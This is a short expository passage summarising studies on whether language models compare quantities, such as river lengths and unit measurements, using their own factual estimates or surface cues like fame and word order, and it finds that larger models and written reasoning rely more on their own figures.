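A similar gap appears with facts about the world. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for each river's length. They then tried to predict the models' choices from three cues: which river is more famous, which comes first in the question, and which is more closely associated with words like "longest". For the smallest models, these cues predicted the choices better than the models' own length estimates did.

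Models with 32 billion parameters relied more on their own figures when those figures were accurate. Lehmann and colleagues also found few choices that neither the cues nor the figures predicted. This is partly because the test has only two options, so whenever the two predictions differ, one of them must match the model's choice.

Asking models of all sizes to reason in writing made them use their own figures more. Sasaki and colleagues saw something similar when they read a few answers from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. To compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it converted the first length to 45.97 mm and correctly chose the second. It also converted units to compare 53.358 cm with 0.047 mm, but remarked that the second length was "a tiny fraction of a millimeter".
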